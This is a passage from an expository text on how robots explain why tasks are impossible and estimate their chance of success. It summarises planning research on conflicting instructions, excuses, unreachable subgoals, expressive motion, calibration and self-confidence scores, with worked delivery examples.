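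In this set of objects, the name of the part was enough to determine the action, so Sattigeri repeated the questions without any image. When the prompt named the part, removing the image raised GPT-5's score from 13 correct answers out of 19 to 17. GPT-5 had apparently been relying on what people usually do with doors and buttons, and the image did not help. But when the prompt gave both the name and the location, removing the image lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 16 to 9. Nineteen objects and one answer per question are too few to be sure about any single model.

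Such associations will usually give a sensible answer about an ordinary door, but they are a poor basis for reporting limits, which tend to come from what is unusual about a particular door, such as a knob that is too high. When Sattigeri added the joint type and the direction in which the part moves, all three models scored lower, although this information ought to help a model that reasons about mechanisms. The prompts also did not describe a robot, so the correct action for a hinged door was the same whatever arm would have to open it.

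## How a robot works out why a task is impossible

The office robot could explain its trouble with the top shelf because it could identify one action, the grasp, and one precondition that didn't hold. Often no single action explains the failure. A planner searches through sequences of actions and returns no plan if none of them reaches the goal. Every sequence fails at some step, but there may be millions of sequences, and they fail at different steps.

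A task can be impossible even when every action in it is possible. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a robot in a room with two locked doors that has to get into the room behind door 1. It can drive, pick up keys and unlock doors, but the key to door 1 is behind door 2, and the key to door 2 is behind door 1. The location of the keys makes the task impossible. No forbidding affordance applies, since the robot's body is adequate for each action.

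Göbelbecker and colleagues ran into this problem with a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the camera missed a cup on the table, the planner could not find a plan for any order involving the cup. The robot could easily detect that it had no plan, but the researchers also wanted it to tell the user what was wrong.

### Five meanings of "I can't"

A robot may also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with planning. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list the conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an instruction:

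- **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it, both normally and at the moment.
- **Priority and timing:** it can do it now, given its other goals.
- **Social role:** its role obliges it to do this for this speaker.
- **Norms:** doing it would not violate a principle.

A robot should explain why it can't do a task, because the reason determines what the person who gave the order should do next. If the robot has never learned to water plants, someone can teach it, but teaching won't help if its arm is broken. If the robot is busy, the person can wait. If the person lacks authority, someone who has it can give the same order. If a norm forbids the task, permission or a precaution may be enough.

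Briggs and Scheutz's program first checks whether the robot knows a procedure for the task. If not, the robot says so. Next the program checks whether the robot should adopt the goal, using this rule:

obl(*α*, *φ*) ∧ ¬per(*α*, ¬*φ*) ⇒ goal(*α*, *φ*)

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and not permitted to leave it undone. A supervisor's wishes create obligations, except for goals reserved for an administrator. The robot is permitted to refuse if there is danger to anyone, including itself. It considers physical inability only in its last check, after it has started the procedure and the procedure has reported a failure.

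In a demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. It replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeats the order, the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person promises to catch it, and the robot accepts and walks forward when told to again.

The two refusals came from different parts of the program, although nothing in the room had changed. A sonar check inside the walking procedure produced the first, and the rule about danger produced the second. As with the book on the colleague's desk, "cannot" was misleading, since the robot needed only a reason to think that walking would be safe. The promise to catch the robot overcame the second refusal because the rule allows exceptions, and it does not require the robot to check that anyone is in position to catch it. Briggs and Scheutz present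 this as a proof of concept and say they wrote the look-up from failed conditions to explanations by hand.

Norms can also cause planning failures. In *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, Li, Siva and colleagues built a robot for a simulated medical environment. The robot recognises where people are and what situation they are in, and when it can't plan a route, it can give those people's privacy as the reason.

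In the puzzle of the two keys, the robot has to work out why the task is impossible from its description of the task. A handwritten list of reasons will not cover the puzzle, because no designer can foresee every arrangement of keys and doors. The robot can work out the reason in at least three ways, which are easiest to compare using a single delivery as an example.

Suppose the robot is in the office with a parcel for the lab. The office opens onto a hall, and there are two ways from the hall into the lab. One is a locked door whose key is inside the lab. The other leads through the kitchen. The person who asked for the delivery has also told the robot to stay out of the kitchen and to keep its warning light on. Under these conditions, the planner finds no plan for delivering the parcel.

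### Finding the instructions that conflict

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that takes instructions in ordinary English and, if a robot cannot satisfy them all, reports a small set of instructions that conflict. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes an extended version in detail.

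The program translates each sentence into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. "Stay out of the kitchen" becomes □¬kitchen. The program stores a tree that links every formula to the sentence it came from. An algorithm then tries to construct a controller that satisfies all the formulas on the given map. If no controller exists, the program looks for a *minimal core*, a set of requirements that the robot can't meet together but could meet if any one were dropped.

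For some conflicts, the program writes out the first few time steps of the task as yes-or-no statements and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether such statements can all be true at once. If they can't, the solver returns a minimal set of clashing statements. A slower method removes requirements one at a time. If removing a requirement makes the task achievable, that requirement belongs to the core. Otherwise, the program discards it and goes on to the next.

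In the delivery example, the task is still impossible without the order about the warning light, so the program discards that order. Removing the order about the kitchen makes the delivery possible, so the program keeps that one. The tree links the formulas to the person's words, so the robot can answer, "I can't take the parcel to the lab, because you told me to stay out of the kitchen."

The method can find conflicts that a person would overlook. In one of Lignos and colleagues' examples, a hospital robot has four instructions: always have the camera on, never use it in restricted areas, avoid the lounge, and start in the central hall, which is restricted. The core includes the instruction to avoid the lounge, though it seems irrelevant. Without that instruction, the robot could move into the lounge, where cameras are allowed, and switch the camera on in the same step.

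Some instructions conflict only if the surroundings behave in a certain way. "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" are compatible until the person walks into the kitchen. In these cases, the program offers a game in which the user plays the robot and the program plays the surroundings. When the user tries a forbidden move, the program displays the instruction that rules it out.

Lignos and colleagues tested the system with 14 people who directed a simulated robot in a search-and-rescue game. It understood 526 of the 559 commands analysed, or 94%. This figure measures only how well the system translated English commands. The researchers demonstrated the explanations only on worked examples, and did not test whether people who read a core repair their instructions any faster.

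In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to goals and also ask how to make the task possible. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. Those two goals form a *minimal unsolvable subset*, which explains why there is no plan. Each of them alone is a *minimal correction set*, a smallest group of goals to give up so that the rest can be achieved. Every correction set contains at least one goal from each unsolvable subset, so a program can compute the correction sets from the unsolvable subsets.

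A language model translates the user's question into a formal query and the result into English, while specialised algorithms compute the conflict that makes the task impossible. The user therefore gets a real reason if the translation is accurate. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues had the system suggest some.

### Finding the smallest change that would help

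When a planning task has no solution, Göbelbecker and colleagues look for a change to the starting situation that would make it solvable, along with a plan that works from there. They call this change an excuse. An excuse must not alter any fact that could directly make the goal true, which rules out "I could deliver the parcel if it were already in the lab".

An excuse is *acceptable* if no part of it would be enough by itself to make the task possible. In the two-key puzzle, moving one key into the robot's room is acceptable but moving both is not. An acceptable excuse is *good* if no other excuse explains it, except that excuses may explain each other in a circle. "Door 1 is locked" is not good, because the key's location explains why the robot doesn't unlock the door. A *perfect* excuse is the good one with the lowest penalty, based on penalties that the designer assigns to different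 kinds of change.

To find excuses, they add pretend actions to the planner's task, each of which changes one fact, such as setting a door to "unlocked". The planner may use them only before the first real action, and each costs more than any reasonable plan made of real actions. A planner that minimises total cost will therefore use pretend actions as little as possible. For the delivery, it could begin by pretending that the lab door is unlocked, then pick up the parcel, drive through the hall and put the parcel down. The robot can then use the pretend step to explain, "I could take the parcel to the lab if the lab door were unlocked."

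However, the planner could make an equally small change by assuming that the robot is holding the key. Each excuse explains the other, since a robot with the key could unlock the door, and if the door were unlocked, it could fetch the key. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare such circular excuses to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket" and count them as good.

Another change of the same size would be to have the robot start in the lab, where it could take the key, unlock the door from inside and come out for the parcel. By the formal definition this is as good an excuse as the other two, but nobody would want it as an explanation, and only the costs the designer assigns to changes can exclude it. How the programmer represents the kitchen ban also matters. The robot can offer "if you let me through the kitchen" only if the ban is stored as a fact that an excuse may change. If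 the ban is built into the driving action, the robot will never suggest lifting it.

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) allows changes to actions and goals as well as to the starting state. In one example, the goods and the truck are at a depot, but the driver is at a coffee shop with no way to walk back. The smallest change that would make the task possible is to have the driver start at the depot. The framework also covers questions about tasks that can be solved, such as what would have to change for every plan to end with the truck back at the depot.

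A robot that has found an excuse may be able to act on it as well as report it. The robot in *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* (2026) makes the change itself, moving blocks to bridge gaps between places it could not otherwise reach. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026), a survey, describes planners that work out in advance which changes would allow a better plan, then watch for those changes during execution. The same technique could let the office robot go ahead with the delivery as soon as somebody unlocks the door.

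### Finding the first subgoal out of reach

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, object that an excuse may not be enough for a person to understand why the task was impossible. They prefer to name a necessary subgoal that the robot can't reach. An impossible task has no successful plans, so the robot can't find necessary subgoals in the obvious way, by looking at what all successful plans have in common.

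They get around this by simplifying the task until it does have some. Someone who asks why a task is impossible probably expected it to be possible, so that person's picture of the task must lack some fact. In their main example a rover has to collect a rock sample that lies on ground too rough for it to cross, and the operator's map doesn't show how rough the ground is. The method takes the robot's full description of the task and a list of the kinds of fact that the person may not know. It then has three steps:

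1. Remove the listed facts, so that the task becomes solvable. Then search for the set of facts that is cheapest to communicate and that makes the task impossible again when restored. The robot has to tell the person these facts.
2. Go back to a slightly simpler version that still has plans, and extract its *landmarks*, which are conditions that every plan must satisfy at some point, along with their order.
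3. Test the landmarks in order in the version where the task is impossible, and report the first one that the robot can't reach.

In the delivery, the person knows their own instructions, so these stay in every version. They may not know which doors are locked or how full the robot's battery is. Restoring the battery level leaves the task solvable, while restoring the locks makes it impossible. Without the locks, every plan has the robot pick up the parcel, carry it into the hall and then carry it into the lab. With the locks, only the last of these is out of reach. The robot can say: "The lab door is locked, so I can bring the parcel as far as the hall but I can't get into the lab." (Supplying the missing fact is a form of model reconciliation, which corrects the listener's picture of the task.)

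Sreedharan and colleagues asked people online which explanations they preferred, using a dialogue in which one person tells another why a package can't go by the requested route. Of 39 valid responses, about 95% favoured a concise explanation over a list of failed plans. In a second study with 60 valid responses, about three quarters preferred an explanation that included the unreachable subgoal to one that only showed how a sample plan fails, and 44% wanted both. The studies measured preferences about a conversation between two people, not whether anyone understood the problem better or could predict what else was impossible.

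### The three answers compared

All three answers about the parcel are true, but they lead to different remedies:

| What the method finds | The robot's answer |
|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | "I can't take the parcel to the lab, because you told me to stay out of the kitchen." |
| An excuse | "I could take the parcel to the lab if the lab door were unlocked." |
| An unreachable subgoal | "The lab door is locked, so I can bring the parcel as far as the hall but I can't get into the lab." |

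If the robot reports the conflict, the person who banned it from the kitchen can lift the ban, but a colleague with a spare key would learn nothing useful. The excuse may send people looking for a key when permission to go through the kitchen would have been enough. The answer about the subgoal doesn't include a remedy, but it is probably the most useful for predicting what the robot can do, since the listener can infer that the robot can't bring anything else to the lab either. A good colleague would probably combine these answers and say, "Somebody has to unlock the lab door, unless you'll let me through the kitchen."

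### Showing a limit by moving

A robot can also communicate a limit without words. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, wanted a robot's movements to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy to lift, a robot that stops with its hand on the cup doesn't make either clear. Their robot keeps its hand where it got stuck and uses the rest of its body to imitate the movement the hand would have made.

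They treat this as an optimisation problem. Let ξ be a sequence of arm positions, *x_f* the place where the hand gets stuck and *x_d* the place it should have reached. The program minimises

*c*(ξ) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ(*t*+1) − ξ(*t*)‖²

on condition that the hand stays at *x_f* and the robot doesn't collide with anything. The second term penalises jerky motion, and λ sets how much smoothness matters. The first term measures how badly the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the missing movement. For each of these points, let *v* be its displacement from the start of the motion to the end, *w* = *x_d* − *x_f* the displacement the hand should have made, and θ the angle between the two. The point contributes

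−‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖ (cos θ)^*k*

to the cost, so the program favours large movements in the right direction. A higher *k* gives direction more weight. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises while the hand stays put. At a locked door, the hand stays on the handle while the rest of the arm moves as if to push it down.

Kwon and colleagues also tried copying the joint angles of a successful movement, which sounds more natural but worked badly, as the elbow went down when the robot was supposed to be lifting. In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, viewers preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and they preferred three repetitions to one.

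In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the optimised movements, and the other half saw the robot back away and repeat the failed approach. Of those who saw the optimised movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of the others. The cause of the failure was harder to convey. The correct cause had an average rank of 1.98 among people who saw the optimised movements and 3.02 among the others, which means many people in the first group still ranked another cause first. This may be partly because the options included "not strong enough", which is hard to tell apart from "too heavy".

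People who compared the two kinds of movement also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it. That willingness is useful to a stuck robot, but it is less clear that the expressive robot deserved the extra trust, since both robots had failed at the same task.

The robot makes this movement only to show people the problem, because it has already detected that it is stuck and has stopped trying to lift the cup. The movement is accurate only if the robot has identified the obstacle correctly. The method also works only for tasks in which the hand can't move any further. It can't show that a robot failed to grasp or see something, or that the kitchen is off limits.

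### Where the explanations fail

All three planning methods reason from a description of the world, so errors in the description can lead to wrong answers. If the lab has another entrance that isn't on the robot's map, the robot will wrongly say with certainty that the parcel can't get there. Göbelbecker and colleagues' method partly addresses this because its excuses can add an object to the description. If the robot says "I could do it if there were a cup on the table", someone might notice that there is a cup and the camera has missed it.

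The description may also misrepresent what the person wanted. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) is about specifications that are defective even though a controller can satisfy them. Its software can reduce the assumptions responsible to a minimal core. *INPROVF* (2025) is a system for robots whose assumptions about their surroundings turn out to be false. It uses language models to propose new skills for completing the task anyway.

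A task may also be impossible for many minimal reasons. Fouilhé and colleagues note that the number of conflicting sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Lignos and colleagues' program analyses one unreachable goal at a time, so a hospital robot that can't deliver meals to six rooms explains only why it can't reach one of them. Someone who fixes that problem may then find another. None of the formal definitions determines which of several equally small reasons the listener most needs.

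Computing the reason can take a long time. Planning itself can be very slow, and Göbelbecker and colleagues proved that deciding whether an excuse exists is in general as hard as planning if the number of added objects is limited. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable for some kinds of planning, meaning that no program can always answer it. Gigante and colleagues found that their more general changes are often no harder to compute than a plan.

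In Göbelbecker and colleagues' tests, a fast search that might miss the best excuse took a few seconds on most delivery tasks. A search guaranteed to find the best excuse took up to 29 minutes on a medium-sized task and ran out of time on larger ones. When the key puzzle was extended to 16 rooms, even the fast search took almost 14 minutes. Sreedharan and colleagues' method solves many planning problems for each explanation, and its average times ranged from 8 seconds for stacking blocks to 34 minutes for a rover with limited energy. A wait of several minutes is acceptable to an engineer debugging a robot but too long for someone standing in a hall with a parcel.

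Most of this work also assumes that the world changes in discrete steps. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) extends the search for unreachable subgoals to tasks with continuous change by finding regions that every successful plan must pass through. Progress has been slow. In 2019 Sreedharan and colleagues described explaining unsolvable tasks as a largely open and under-studied problem, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes it in almost the same words.

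Establishing that a task is impossible for a robot arm can be difficult. Many robots plan arm movements by sampling positions at random and connecting those that avoid collisions. If such a planner finds no path, there may be none, or it may not have sampled enough positions. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, look for a proof that no path exists. Their program traces the barriers that obstacles form in the space of all possible joint positions, and checks whether they separate the arm's starting position from its goal. If they do, no path exists, at least at the resolution of the analysis, and the program can identify the obstacle responsible. This took seconds for arms with four joints and up to four minutes for arms with five, but many commercial arms have six or seven. Until such proofs are practical for those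 arms, a robot whose planner has run out of time can truthfully say only that it hasn't found a path.

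## How a robot estimates its chance of success

Most limits on what a robot can do make failure more likely rather than certain. An office robot may be able to reach a book on the lower shelf but still drop it one time in five, because the cover is glossy or the gripper closes slightly off centre. If someone asks whether it can fetch the book, a plain "yes" would mislead them. An estimate of its chance of success would help them decide whether to send the robot or go themselves.

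A robot should update its estimate as the task goes on. Its chance of success rises once it has found the book, for example, and its chance of arriving on time falls if it spends ten minutes stuck behind a trolley. When the task ends, the outcome is new evidence about how the robot will do next time.

### From counting successes to a probability

Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, describe a method for robots that follow explicit plans. It estimates how likely the robot is to succeed, which action is most likely to fail, and how long the task will take. Besides preconditions, the programmer attaches three other kinds of condition to each action:

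- **Operating conditions** must hold while the action is under way.
- **Success conditions** are true afterwards if the action worked.
- **Failure conditions** describe the states the robot may end up in if it didn't.

To pour from a cup, for example, the robot must start with a full cup and hold it throughout, and the cup should be empty at the end. Fullness can't be an operating condition because the cup empties as the robot pours.

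Every time the robot performs an action, the program records which preconditions held and which success conditions were met. The share of successes is its estimate of P(success conditions | action, preconditions), the probability that the action succeeds given that the preconditions hold. If the robot has tried to grasp a book 25 times and ended up holding it 20 times, the estimate is 20/25, or 0.80. When an action has several independent success conditions, the program estimates the probability of each and multiplies them.

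The program ignores everything that isn't on the list of conditions, so it can reuse its experience. A robot that has practised picking up large gears in a room that also contains small ones can use the same estimate when the small ones are gone. A model that treated every complete state of the room as different would have to learn the estimate again.

For a plan with several steps, the robot multiplies the success rates:

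P(plan succeeds) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds) × … × P(step *n* succeeds)

Suppose the office robot has a success rate of 0.95 for driving to the library, 0.90 for finding the book and 0.80 for grasping it. Its chance of completing all three steps is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684. The robot will therefore fail to get the book almost one time in three, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

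The same numbers show where the plan is likely to fail. The chance of failing at a given step is the chance of getting that far multiplied by the step's failure rate:

| Step | Success rate | Chance that the plan fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the library | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Find the book | 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Grasp the book | 0.80 | 0.855 × 0.20 = 0.171 |

The grasp is the weakest step and accounts for more than half of all failures. If someone in the library handed the robot the book, its chance of success would rise to about 0.86. Clearing the corridor so that the robot always arrives would raise it only to 0.72. In a longer plan, the step with the lowest success rate may not cause the most failures, because the robot reaches late steps less often than early ones.

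These figures are less precise than they look. Twenty successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 0.61 and 0.91. Even if the other two rates were exact, the robot's chance of getting the book could be as low as 0.52 or as high as 0.78. It is therefore better for the robot to answer "about two times in three" than "68.4%".

### Failures that appear later

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that a plan fails at the first step that goes wrong. Frasca and Scheutz give an example where this is misleading. A robot has to pick up a caddy (a tray with compartments for parts), drive to a desk and put the caddy down. If the caddy slips out of the gripper, the robot can still drive to the desk, since driving doesn't require holding anything. The plan fails only at the desk, where the robot has no caddy to put down. Someone who wants to help needs to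 know that the robot is at the desk without the caddy.

Multiplying the success probabilities of the individual actions can also underestimate the robot's chance of completing the task. For example, picking up the caddy should leave the arm raised. If the arm stays low, the action has not met one of its success conditions, so it counts as a failure in the multiplication. But the robot may well complete the task, because none of the later steps has a raised arm as a precondition.

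The program therefore simulates the plan many times, starting from the current situation. At each step it does the following:

1. It checks the step's preconditions against the simulated situation, and ends the run if they don't hold.
2. It draws a duration and an outcome at random, using the recorded frequencies.
3. It updates the simulated situation and goes on to the next step.

If a step is itself a small plan, the program simulates that plan in the same way. The share of runs that reach the end is the estimated chance of success, and the other runs show where the robot is likely to fail and what state it will be in. (The published pseudocode ends a run as soon as any action misses its success conditions, so it would stop when the caddy slips. To reproduce the example, the program has to continue until a precondition fails.)

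In this kind of simulation, a grasp succeeds 80% of the time only because real grasps succeeded at that rate. The program doesn't model any physics, such as the caddy's weight or the gripper's friction.

### The test at the parts tables

Frasca and Scheutz tested the method on a task from FetchIt!, a robotics competition held in 2019. A wheeled robot with one arm collects screws, gears and gearbox parts from tables around an arena, puts them in a caddy and delivers the caddy to an inspection table. The tables leave a free area of two metres by two, which is tight for a robot with a base 56 cm wide. To gather experience, the robot tried to fetch each kind of part 25 times and to assemble a whole caddy 25 times. The program then simulated each test task 15 times, and the robot carried it out 15 times.

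Frasca and Scheutz report that the program accurately predicted the success rate for fetching a large gear and correctly identified picking up the gear as the most likely point of failure. They found a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.3 between the predicted and actual completion times. This measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

Assembling the caddy was harder to predict. Most failures occurred where the simulation had predicted, but it did not predict that the real robot would also fail to deliver the caddy because its motion planner could not find a way for the arm to grasp it. The divergence for completion times was 4.9, which Frasca and Scheutz attribute to the larger number of actions. They expect more training to help because the robot would experience more kinds of failure.

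Fifteen runs are enough to reveal a badly wrong estimate but not a moderately wrong one. A robot with a true success rate of 80% will usually succeed in 10 to 14 of 15 runs, or 67% to 93%. The 15 simulated runs add just as much noise, which was avoidable because simulating the plan thousands of times would have taken very little computing time.

### Asking the robot

Two years earlier, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can You Do This?* how a person could ask for such estimates in ordinary English. They demonstrated this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, using a short dance as the example.

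Before the dance, the instructor asks whether the robot knows how to dance. It says yes and, when asked to describe the dance, lists seven arm and head movements. It puts the probability that it can dance at 0.9. The instructor then tells it to start and, partway through, to pause. The robot can say that it is looking right, that it looked left before and that it will look forward next. After the dance, it gives its probability of success as 0.91667.

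The researchers had set the initial 0.9 themselves. The robot would get the new figure if it treated the 0.9 as the result of five earlier attempts and added one success. One dance should change the estimate a little, but it is too little evidence for reporting the estimate to five decimal places.

For an action it has never tried, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the steps and assumes 0.5 for any basic movement that is new to it. If all seven movements in the dance were new, its estimate would be 0.5 to the seventh power, or less than 1%. Someone who heard that figure would conclude that the robot was bad at dancing, when it had no evidence either way. The robot would be more informative if it said "I've never tried."

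The program could do less during and after the task than before it. Halfway through the dance, it would still have given the probability as 0.9, because it still counted the steps the robot had already completed. In the library example, the office robot should raise its estimate from 0.68 to 0.80 once it has found the book. After a task, the program could report the updated probability but could not yet explain a failure. Frasca and colleagues also point out that the program kept a single success rate for each action regardless of the surroundings, so it would have given the same estimate for picking up an object from an empty table as from a cluttered one.

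### When an estimate is right

If a robot estimates a 0.9 chance of completing a dance, one attempt can't show whether the estimate is right, since a robot with a 0.5 chance would also succeed half the time. Estimates have to be checked over many tasks. If the robot is calibrated, it will succeed at about 90% of the tasks it rates at 0.9, and its success rates will match its other ratings too.

Suppose the office robot makes 100 deliveries, and rates half of them at 0.9 and half at 0.6. Here are two possible sets of results:

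| Robot's estimate | Deliveries | Successes, calibrated robot | Successes, overconfident robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

In the last column, the deliveries rated at 0.9 succeeded 70% of the time and those rated at 0.6 only 40% of the time. This robot is overconfident but still ranks the deliveries correctly, so its estimates would help someone choose between two errands. They would be a poor guide to whether either errand was safe enough to give the robot.

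A useful estimate needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that it is higher for the attempts that succeed than for those that fail. The calibrated robot succeeded in 75 of its 100 deliveries, so it could have rated every one at 0.75 and still been calibrated, but nobody could have used those ratings to identify which deliveries were more likely to fail.

### Scoring the outcome and the planner

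A success rate also hides how good the successes are and how bad the failures. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence is an attempt to give a fuller picture by splitting a robot's confidence into several factors. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, worked out how to compute one of them, and Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give the fullest account of the framework. It has five factors:

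- **Alignment with the user's intent:** has the robot correctly translated what the person wants into a task?
- **Model validity:** is the robot's model of the world close enough to reality?
- **Solver quality:** is the robot's planning method good enough for this task?
- **Expected outcome:** if the robot follows its plan, are the likely results acceptable?
- **Past experience:** how have similar tasks gone before?

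Only solver quality and expected outcome have worked-out formulas so far. Both formulas assume that the robot plans with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the reward for each action and the probability of each situation that could follow. In the running example, a delivery vehicle has to cross a road network before a pursuer catches it. It gets a large reward for arriving, a large penalty if it is caught and a small penalty for every step on the road.

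To score the expected outcome, the program simulates the delivery many times and adds up the reward in each run. An evaluator chooses the lowest total that would be acceptable. Let *U* be the average amount by which runs exceed this standard, counting zero for runs that fall short of it, and let *L* be the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that meet it. In its simplest form the score is

(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

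which runs from −1 (certain to fall short) to 1 (certain to do better than the standard). Suppose a task is equally likely to end 25 points above the standard or 5 points below it. Then *U* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5 and the score is 10/15, or about 0.67, although the robot will fall short half the time. The score is therefore not a probability, and a robot that reported it as "67% confident" would mislead people.

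The score can also hide rare disasters. A task that ends 1 point above the standard 99 times in 100 and 99 points below it once has a score of 0, the same as a task that is equally likely to end 1 point above or 1 point below. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different risks can produce the same score, and suggest using several thresholds or scoring different kinds of outcome separately. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they recommend a version based on the odds of success.

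Solver quality matters because the best possible plan often takes too long to compute, so robots use approximations. The program compares the rewards that the robot's own planner is likely to earn with those of a slower, trusted planner. It measures how far apart the two distributions *P* and *Q* are with the Hellinger distance *H*, where

*H*² = 1 − ∫ √(*P*(*r*) *Q*(*r*)) d*r*

The difference between the two planners' distributions of results is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The program adjusts this number for which planner does better and by how much, then converts it to a score between 0 and 2, where 1 means the robot's planner is as good as the trusted one. Neural networks predict the trusted planner's results, because running that planner on every new task would defeat the purpose. Israelsen and colleagues trained them on 341 randomly generated road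 networks.

In simulation, both scores behaved roughly as intended. The outcome score rose as the road network offered more escape routes, and indicated no confidence where capture was unavoidable. On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked 9 steps ahead, and planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead were about as good. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead came close. A robot that scores its planner this way could recognise that a planner that works well in a small building is inadequate in a large one.

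Oddly, on the larger map, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, higher than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that the planners that looked moderately far ahead predicted the pursuer's approach and delayed, and so lost points for loitering.

### Reassessing after a surprise

An estimate made before the task goes out of date when the surroundings change. The robot could recompute it constantly, but this can take a lot of computing power. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, have the robot recompute it only when something unexpected happens. (Their earlier work suggests that estimates given before a task help operators decide when to rely on a robot.)

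Before setting out, the robot simulates the task and stores what it expects to observe at each moment. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using a *surprise index*, the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it made. A lower index means a bigger surprise. Suppose the robot expects to see no craters with probability 0.70, one with 0.20, two with 0.07 and three with 0.03. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so seeing two craters would make the robot simulate the rest of the task again from where it is now.

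In a simulation used to test this, a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot chose the destination where it was most confident of success. It made 100 delivery attempts under each condition.

When the obstacles stayed where the robot's map showed them, robots that estimated their chances once did as well as robots that reassessed them, and both made more deliveries than robots that chose a destination at random. When the obstacles moved after ten time steps without the robot's knowledge, the robots that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the other two kinds. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

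These results show that reassessing is better than not reassessing, but Conlon and colleagues did not test a robot that reassessed at regular intervals, so it's unclear whether waiting for a surprise is the best way to decide when to reassess. The test also favoured the method. The robot's model exactly matched the simulated world except for the obstacles it hadn't been told about, and the two quantities it monitored for surprises were the numbers of craters and dust zones in view.

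### Checking the assumptions

A robot can also check directly for causes of failure. Every program that controls a robot relies on assumptions, such as that the camera shows true colours or that the wheels turn at the commanded speed. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues have programmers list these assumptions and write a small check, called an *alignment checker*, for each one. *Progress checkers* measure overall progress on the task, such as how far the robot has travelled.

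The robot then compares its current readings with those from earlier attempts. It finds the most similar moments in its training data and looks at how much longer than planned the rest of the task took in each case. If *t* is the time already spent, *C* the time the remainder should take if everything goes to plan, and *η* the factor by which a similar attempt overran, then

predicted total time = *t* + *C* × *η*

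Suppose a robot arm has 300 seconds to arrange some blocks. After 100 seconds it has ten moves left, at nine seconds each, so *C* is 90. In the three most similar past cases, *η* was 1.2, 1.5 and 2.5. Multiplying *C* by each value and adding the 100 seconds already used gives predicted totals of 208, 235 and 325 seconds. Two of the three totals are within the limit, so the estimated chance of success is 2/3 if the cases have equal weight. The actual program gives more weight to more similar cases.

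Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that navigated mazes and on a physical Sawyer arm that arranged nine coloured blocks on a table. For one of the simulated robots, they also checked whether violated assumptions were associated with poor performance. The rate of violations correlated strongly with completion time in all four of its mazes, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.89.

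The physical arm made 30 training runs and 30 test runs. In each set, 10 runs took place under normal conditions, and researchers altered camera settings such as brightness and hue in the other 20. In all three case studies, the robot's predictions separated successes from failures well once half the allotted time had passed. The alignment checkers were usually informative much earlier than the progress checkers, because a bad camera image is visible immediately while slow progress takes time to show. The tests measured only how well the predictions separated successes from failures, so they did not show whether 70% of the attempts rated at 0.7 would succeed.

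Sudden changes revealed more about the method's weaknesses. When the researchers altered the arm's camera 54 seconds into a run, the estimate dropped quickly and the robot failed. In another run, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The alignment checkers didn't detect this because the one meant to detect moving objects didn't work properly, and nothing similar had happened in training. An estimate based on these checkers alone still rated success more likely than failure. The progress checkers detected the problem after 30 to 40 seconds.

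A robot can also detect a violation and still predict its chance of success wrongly. One of the simulated robots had wheel damage so severe that it drove in circles. It detected that its assumptions were violated but kept predicting success for a long time, because the damage was worse than anything in its training data.

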